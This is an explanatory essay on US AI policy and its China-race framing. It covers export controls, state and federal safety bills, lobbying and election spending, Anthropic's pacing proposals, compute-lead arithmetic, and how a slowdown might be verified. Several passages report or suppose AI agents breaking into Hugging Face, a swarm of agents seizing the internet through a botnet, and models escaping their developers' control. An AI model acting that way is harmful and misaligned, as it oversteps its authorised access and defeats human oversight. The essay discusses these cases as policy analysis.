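The same thing happened in 2021, when members of the House proposed several bills to limit the power of the largest technology companies. An industry lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper warning that the bills threatened national security, and 12 former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of those companies, Politico found that all 12 had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. President Biden had already rejected the argument that July in an executive order, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was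 more competition, not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". The bills still failed to pass. During the same period, China was getting tougher on its own technology giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

### Military money and chip controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more research funding, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, less than half of what the commission wanted.

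It had more success with chip policy. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the policy to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at Schmidt's commission, and Ben Buchanan, the Biden adviser who wants the United States to reach human-level AI first. By the end of Biden's term, according to Axios, every background conversation with his top officials "came back to China".

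US export controls have left Chinese labs short of chips but haven't stopped them from building good models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had used H800s, slower chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the controls.

### California's safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

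The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. That objection was not about China, so the website's sponsors got the result they wanted, but perhaps not because of their argument.

Their victory also didn't last. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws.

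### Trump's reversal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks said the model proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Companies had been following the order for little more than a year, and American models were still ahead, so R1 was weak evidence that the order had held them back.

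Vice President JD Vance made the argument at a summit in Paris in February. He warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian regimes were using AI for surveillance and propaganda. He also cautioned European governments against working with such regimes, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The United States then declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration, which China signed.

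The White House also asked companies what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI's submission of 13 March 2025 warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer says that OpenAI named China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI's use of China to argue about copyright is more telling than the number of mentions, which means little without the document's length or a count for other companies. Transformer also doesn't explain how it counted, for example whether "CCP" counts as China.

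Other companies used similar language. Google described "a global AI competition" and asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic supported the goal of American "dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly.

The companies got much of what they had asked for. In his Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race", Trump told agencies to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction and buy more AI, and he discouraged states from regulating AI. But he had wanted most of this before any company wrote to him, so the submissions may have changed little.

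### Preemption

Since 2025, the AI industry's main goal has been preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Companies say dozens of different state laws would slow them down. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said a "patchwork" of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said that America should "outrace" China and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Democrats at the hearing also wanted to beat China. Two weeks later the House passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. But the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, and many Republicans defended their states' right to protect children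 and artists.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order can put pressure on states, but only Congress or a court can set their laws aside.

By 2026 Congress was debating what companies should accept in return for preemption of state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would replace state laws on frontier AI with a national system of independent evaluators. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan released a new version with a "federal floor" in November. A floor normally lets states pass stricter laws, which is close to the opposite of what the industry wanted.

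### One premise, opposite policies

Almost everyone in these disputes agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China. They drew opposite conclusions from it.

| Proposal | China as a reason for it | China as a reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to China | Sacks and Nvidia: China will depend on American technology | Biden's officials and Anthropic: China will get the computing power it lacks |
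| Government oversight of powerful models | Anthropic: officials must know what the models can do as China builds its own | Cruz, Vance and Andreessen Horowitz: rules will slow American companies |
| Breaking up or restraining big technology companies | Biden: competition at home makes the country stronger | Zuckerberg and the industry lobby: Chinese companies will take over |

All sides agree that China must not win, but each needs a further claim to justify its policy. Sacks has to show that Chinese customers would stay dependent on American chips, while Biden's officials had to show that a lack of chips would keep China behind. Cruz has to show that safety rules cause enough delay to matter. These disputed claims can be tested against evidence, and speakers who only repeat that China must not win skip them.

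Dario Amodei has drawn both conclusions. In July 2023 he warned senators of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, but also told them that an American pause would hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values".

### Does deregulation make the country safer?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real and asks whether dropping safety rules would help the United States win it. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and the security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers of moving fast with few rules.

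Abiri's best evidence is that the American lead over China has shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri explains that methods spread through published research, open-weight models and people changing jobs, and that matching an older model keeps getting cheaper. The price of running a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) in about two years.

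The test scores exaggerate how fast the gap closed, because the best models were nearing the maximum score on MMLU and had little room to pull ahead. But more recent estimates still put Chinese models only about three to seven months behind.

Accelerationists can also use this evidence, arguing that if the lead is only a few months, the country shouldn't adopt a rule that delays its companies by a few months. Whether a rule would cause that delay depends on what it requires. A company can publish its safety policy without delaying anything, but if it had to wait for a licence before each release, it might well lose several months, which would erase such a short lead.

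Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". That gives the standards too much credit, since both carmakers also received generous subsidies. The research Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, but carmaking is a poor guide to the AI industry, which releases new models every few months.

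China's own rules are a better comparison. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services, apparently to help the industry. They still make companies register their algorithms and pass security assessments, yet Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier. Those rules are largely about political content, though, so they don't show how much strict tests for dangerous abilities would slow labs down. Abiri thinks each country is loosening its rules for fear of the other, and that both end up less safe.

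Abiri then lists the dangers of light regulation. In the near term, it would leave the country open to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda, and later to biological weapons that small groups could build with AI's help. In the long term, companies racing to build AGI might release a system they can't control. The argument is strongest for dangers that originate in the United States. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without Chinese involvement, and a bigger American lead would not have prevented it. The argument is weaker for propaganda and hacking by foreign governments, because they can use Chinese models that no American law covers.

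The accelerationists' other objection is that rules entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and testing teams. This is often true of regulation, but SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei also says the large companies all hated SB 1047, far more than they usually hate legislation, which suggests they didn't expect it to protect them. Andreessen's allies had a better point about open-weight models, because a start-up that builds on a free model from Meta would suffer if the law made Meta stop publishing it.

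### Who gains?

People on all sides have money or influence at stake. Several of Trump's technology advisers came from companies that want fewer rules. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, include executives of Sacks's investment firm.

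The cautious side also has a wealthy funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that focuses on global catastrophes. It funded RAND and Georgetown University's CSET, two research centres that shaped Biden's thinking on AI, and a programme that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its own founder joined Anthropic in 2025. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which has published much of the reporting on the other side's lobbying. The foundation wouldn't profit from safety rules the way Nvidia profits from chip sales, but one donor's views have greatly influenced what Washington hears about AI risk.

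Anthropic is the hardest case because it sells frontier models and campaigns for rules on them. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Critics think Amodei wants laws that would hold back cheaper rivals, especially open-weight models.

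Amodei has been unusually involved in writing such laws. In a December 2026 post, he said that he had personally drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047, written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes the company played a key part in passing the Illinois law. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that many readers were furious that the head of a private company was designing the rules for his own industry.

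### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Independent evaluators would examine AI companies and their models, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger they found. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

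Safety advocates were angry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists the main complaints:

- Evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards. AI companies could choose and pay them, so evaluators would compete to be cheap and undemanding.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would have to weigh the harm to the company and its users from blocking the model, but the draft didn't mention the harm from leaving it on sale.
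- The law would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set safety standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Hashim thinks the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though better on computer security, models that escape, and AI that does AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only turned the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things it wanted. He said the thresholds came from California law, and the power to halt a model was so great that courts should guard against its abuse. He admitted the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that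 some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Amodei later took responsibility for the mistakes and said he had never read the draft, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law.

Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk that year for refusing to drop its restrictions. A court might well protect a company from a vindictive official. But a rule that lets the government act only when disaster is imminent works badly for dangers that nobody fully understands until after the disaster.

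The draft also weakens the theory that Anthropic wants strict rules to crush its rivals, because the draft's rules were looser than those Congress was already considering. They would have been convenient for any large developer, including Anthropic. Conservatives weren't persuaded either. When Amodei again asked Congress for regulation at the end of November, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in National Review, that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

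### The 2026 midterms

Both sides also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Public First started a few months later to counter it.

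| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

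Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. More than a quarter of it went to one Democratic primary, where Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores. The group wanted to make an example of him because he had co-written New York's frontier AI law. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

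Leading the Future then began to lose support. It received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, and that a spokesman for another big donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving. In the general election the group spent mostly on safe seats. Its only large spending on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

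The election results are poor evidence of how voters felt about AI, because most Republicans in close races lost whichever side's AI money they had taken. In a New York Times poll before the election, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the candidates whom crypto and AI groups supported had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided. But most of that $250 million came from the crypto industry, so those losses are also weak evidence about AI.

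Local votes are clearer evidence, because each was on a single issue. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, although Trump had said in September that only China was happy about the opposition to them. People who worried about their electricity bills or their neighbourhood evidently didn't think the race with China was a good enough reason to accept a data centre.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects them to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. That seems optimistic, because Trump would have to sign the law or enough Republicans would have to help override his veto. Trump has so far treated calls for caution as helping China.

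## Could the United States slow down without losing its lead?

Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, say that slowing down would let China win the AI race. They could well be right if the United States alone slowed down for a long time. But the safety rules that American legislators have passed so far delay companies by days, while American models are about three to seven months ahead. Dario Amodei's plan is harder to reconcile with keeping that lead, because he hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research.

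### Amodei's plan

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors, and safety work might not keep up. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

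He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

- Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
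- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to outside evaluation, whatever its rivals did. Amodei stressed that companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

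Many people inside the labs already wanted something like this. In July, 1,134 employees had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development, a smaller request than asking for a slowdown, as Stanciuc reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. Musk backed Amodei, and so did Altman, who promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

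### Trump, Johnson and Sacks reply

Reporters asked Trump about the proposal on 13 September at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces", which he didn't identify, were bringing up dangers that would never happen.

Johnson told CNN the same day that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. If Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, he said, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, so Johnson was partly answering a different proposal.

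David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also accused them of selfish motives, because a company could owe enormous damages if its product enabled a serious cyberattack.

Sacks was right that no company needs permission to admit evaluators or delay its own model. But companies may need permission to agree with competitors on a common pace, because antitrust law restricts such agreements. His point about damages is hardly an argument against slowing down, because if fear of lawsuits makes companies more careful, liability law is working as intended.

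### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, because Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use "super intelligence" as their new term for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

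1. Staff monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. They also make sure that models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
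4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

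The accord and the first part of Amodei's plan both involve outside checks. But an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the accord, whereas Amodei wants evaluators who work inside the company all the time. The accord also doesn't limit speed.

### Talks with China

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026). Within days Trump dismissed calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, "Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety", 2026). In Shenzhen in November he said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

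A hotline for incidents is useful even between governments that don't trust each other. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese company, Beijing could quickly learn through the hotline that the attack was an accident. But neither the hotline nor anything else the two governments have announced would slow down the training of AI models.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in November

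On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, test the models, submit to audits and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI, and would pace frontier development more generally. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

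He announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It had paused public releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making AI more capable. If Anthropic built four such models a year, its researchers would work without the newest one for eight weeks of that year.

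Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the six-week delay to training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, its chips can do other work, and its rivals haven't stopped. If the forecast is right, the delay does almost no harm to the American lead, but it also gives safety researchers almost no extra time before dangerous capabilities arrive.

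Also on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get". A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

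### How would anyone measure the limit?

A limit on ability requires a way to measure it. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. Researchers take a passage and note the probability that the model gave to each word before seeing it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. For example, if the model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity it would have if it had chosen each word from four equally likely options.

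Perplexity has advantages as a measure. It falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, so a company can estimate before a big training run whether the model will exceed a limit. An evaluator can also measure it on private text that no developer has seen.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but he thinks the measure misses much of what makes models capable. In Anthropic's "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), he argued that companies could easily game it and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. If two models predict text equally well and one then spends months practising how to break into computers, that model becomes far more dangerous, but its perplexity may not improve.

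Perplexity also seems unlikely to show when a model exceeds human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models of the time predicted the next word better than people did. By that test, AI exceeded human ability years ago, when it could barely write a working program. A limit would therefore need additional tests, including long practical tasks and attempts to automate AI research. These take longer to run, and companies would dispute each of them.

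### What do safety rules cost?

Johnson's claim that regulation would lose the race is partly quantitative. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to work out the numbers in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He started from the estimate that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, then asked how much of it safety rules would use up.

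The laws he considered, such as California's SB 53, require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, and guessed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to the cost. People at AI labs told him the true figure was perhaps ten times higher, or 1 percent, once he counted complexity, staff and delay. He added another 1 percent for rules that might follow, such as outside audits and a system for tracking chips.

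A company that pays 2 percent more for each unit of training gets a slightly smaller model for the same budget, so the tenfold lead shrinks to about 9.8 to 1. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor converts the lead into time. If the computing power used for frontier models grows fourfold a year, a tenfold lead equals log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. The extra 2 percent cost shortens that lead by log 1.02 ÷ log 4 = 0.014 years, or about five days.

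Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, and Gan's model of the race also assumes fourfold growth. The rate may have changed since then, but this matters less because the lead and the loss from slowing down would both change with it.

| Yearly growth in computing power | A tenfold lead is worth | A 2% cost is worth |
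|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 7 days |
| Fourfold | 20 months | 5 days |
| Fivefold | 17 months | 4–5 days |

Alexander's 2 percent figure is the weak point in his argument. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that rules slow a company down by far more than their direct cost. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but everyone else has to wait for the lawyers. The young prodigies whom AI labs want to hire may also dislike paperwork. Alexander's figure includes some allowance for delay, but it comes from a few conversations with unnamed people, so his argument should also be tested with a much higher figure.

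| What happens | Time lost at fourfold growth |
|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 5 days |
| Alexander's estimate is ten times too low, and they add 20% | 7 weeks |
| Ten different rules add 10% each, so training costs double | 6 months |
| Chip sales to China cut the lead in computing power from tenfold to twofold | 14 months |

Even 20 percent would be manageable, but ten expensive rules at once would not be, and Alexander concedes that they could decide a close race. The largest loss in the table, however, comes from selling chips. Alexander took the twofold figure from projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026 if Washington allowed exports of advanced chips. The total lead would shrink more slowly than that, since American data centres would keep the chips they already have. Still, anyone worried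 mainly about the lead over China should care far more about chip sales than about safety tests. Sacks has argued for allowing the sales while opposing the rules.

### Why does ten times the computing power buy only a few months?

A tenfold lead in computing power should put a country's models about 20 months ahead, but American models are only about three to seven months ahead. Both figures can be right, for three reasons.

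Developers keep finding better methods, and these methods spread. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling roughly threefold a year. If Chinese labs learn the new methods almost as soon as American labs do, their models benefit from both more chips (fourfold a year) and better methods (threefold), so they improve by a factor of about 12 a year. At that rate, the labs make up a tenfold disadvantage in 11 months instead of 20.

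Several companies also share the American chips, and each uses many of its own to serve customers rather than to train models. If the largest American training run is only four times the size of the largest Chinese one, the gap falls to about seven months.

Chinese labs also copy through distillation. If this makes their training twice as effective, a fourfold disadvantage has the effect of a twofold one, and the gap is a little over three months. These inputs are illustrative, and other combinations would give similar results, but they show that ordinary factors can explain the gap.

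The extra chips still let the United States run more copies of a model, and they also give it some protection if it slows down. An American company that paused for two months could restart with more chips than any Chinese lab has, and could probably regain some of the lead it lost.

A delay affects the lead differently from a cost, however. If all American labs stopped training for six weeks and Chinese labs did not, the gap could shrink by up to six weeks. It would probably shrink by less, because Chinese labs that learn from American models would have fewer new ones to learn from. A rule that made companies wait six weeks before releasing a finished model would shrink the gap even less, since they could train the next one while they waited.

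So the United States could delay for several weeks without losing its lead, and perhaps for two or three months if it accepted some risk. To get Amodei's extra year or two, it would have to lengthen its lead by stopping smuggling and distillation, or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei asks for both. But tighter chip controls may make China less willing to trust an American offer to slow down together.

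### Could anyone check that China had slowed down?

An agreement with China would achieve little if either side could cheat. Embedded evaluators would make cheating harder inside American companies, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. But China is unlikely to let a team from METR work inside DeepSeek, and the US government would not welcome Chinese inspectors at Anthropic.

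Governments could count chips instead. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips working closely together, and a data centre that large uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Chips could also carry tags that report their location. Alexander points out that such tags would help end smuggling as well as monitor a pause, so even someone who cares only about beating China has a reason to want them.

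But counting chips gets less reliable every year. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed to train a model by two-thirds a year, one that takes 90,000 chips now will take 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. China's many small data centres would make counting even harder. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors can't see the new ideas that make this necessary.

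This suggests that an agreement could delay AI by a few years more easily than it could stop it for good. *Contain and verify*, a LessWrong essay about the endgame of US–China competition, proposes that the two countries commit to preventing superintelligence, a commitment everyone on Earth would eventually have to follow. One reader replied that a ban on further development would be unstable in a world that already had powerful AI. That may be true over decades, but Amodei's plan needs an agreement to hold for only a year or two, during which a giant data centre would still be difficult to hide.

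### Would antitrust law allow companies to slow down together?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If carmakers agreed not to sell better cars for a year, prosecutors would probably take them to court, and an agreement among AI companies not to train better models looks rather similar. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on price competition among its members, although the society said that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

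Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Lawfare's analyst argues that antitrust law discourages such cooperation even if it would be legal, because companies don't know what the law allows. Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and want safety talks to take a different form. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that met to discuss safety could also agree to keep prices high or shut out a new competitor. But a waiver doesn't have to be broad. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements that protect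 participants from antitrust claims. Officials could attend the meetings and publish what was decided. The administration is a bigger obstacle than the law, because it would have to want an agreement.

Companies can share test results and safety methods without agreeing on how fast to go. Each could also publicly slow down on its own, as Anthropic has done, and see who follows.

### What if a model leaks or a company refuses?

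Slowing down doesn't help much if someone steals the best model. A thief who copied the parameters of an unreleased American model would quickly gain months of progress, and a pause would give the thief longer to try. Any slowdown should therefore start with better computer security. Safety laws can help, because SB 53 makes large companies report how they protect unreleased models, and measures that stop an AI from escaping a data centre also make it harder for spies to get in. Alexander thinks it is too early to know whether such laws would lengthen or shorten the American lead.

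Anthropic's decision to hold back new models also protects against distillation, since nobody can train on the answers of a model they can't use, but it doesn't protect against theft.

In *Three Points on AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), the economist Nicholas Decker argues that companies can afford expensive precautions only if they have a lead and some market power. If the careful companies at the front paused, he argues, the ones behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he sees less value in waiting than Amodei does. The company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

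In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one leading lab stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and product work, and start again if nobody follows. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, so it could begin without negotiating with anyone. At worst, it would lose as much time as the pause lasted. Irving thinks this may be easier than getting several companies to promise to stop if the others do, because each would then have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had stopped.

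A pause like this would also show how rivals respond when one company slows down. Anthropic's delay until January is a small test of this, though six weeks may be too short for a rival to change its plans.

Only a government can force an unwilling company to stop, and the US government has shown that it can act. In June 2026 it caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Rasser wants the government to have milder options, so that an evaluator's report could lead first to extra monitoring, then to limits on certain uses, and to a shutdown only as a last resort. If officials can only shut a model down, they may do so too late or too often.

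### People who want to stop now

Some critics think pacing is far too timid. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She doubts that a world that stopped AI would forget to start again. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

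Her argument is strong if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control. It is weaker against Amodei's fear that an authoritarian government would keep developing AI, because a halt by the United States alone would not remove the danger and might only change who creates it.

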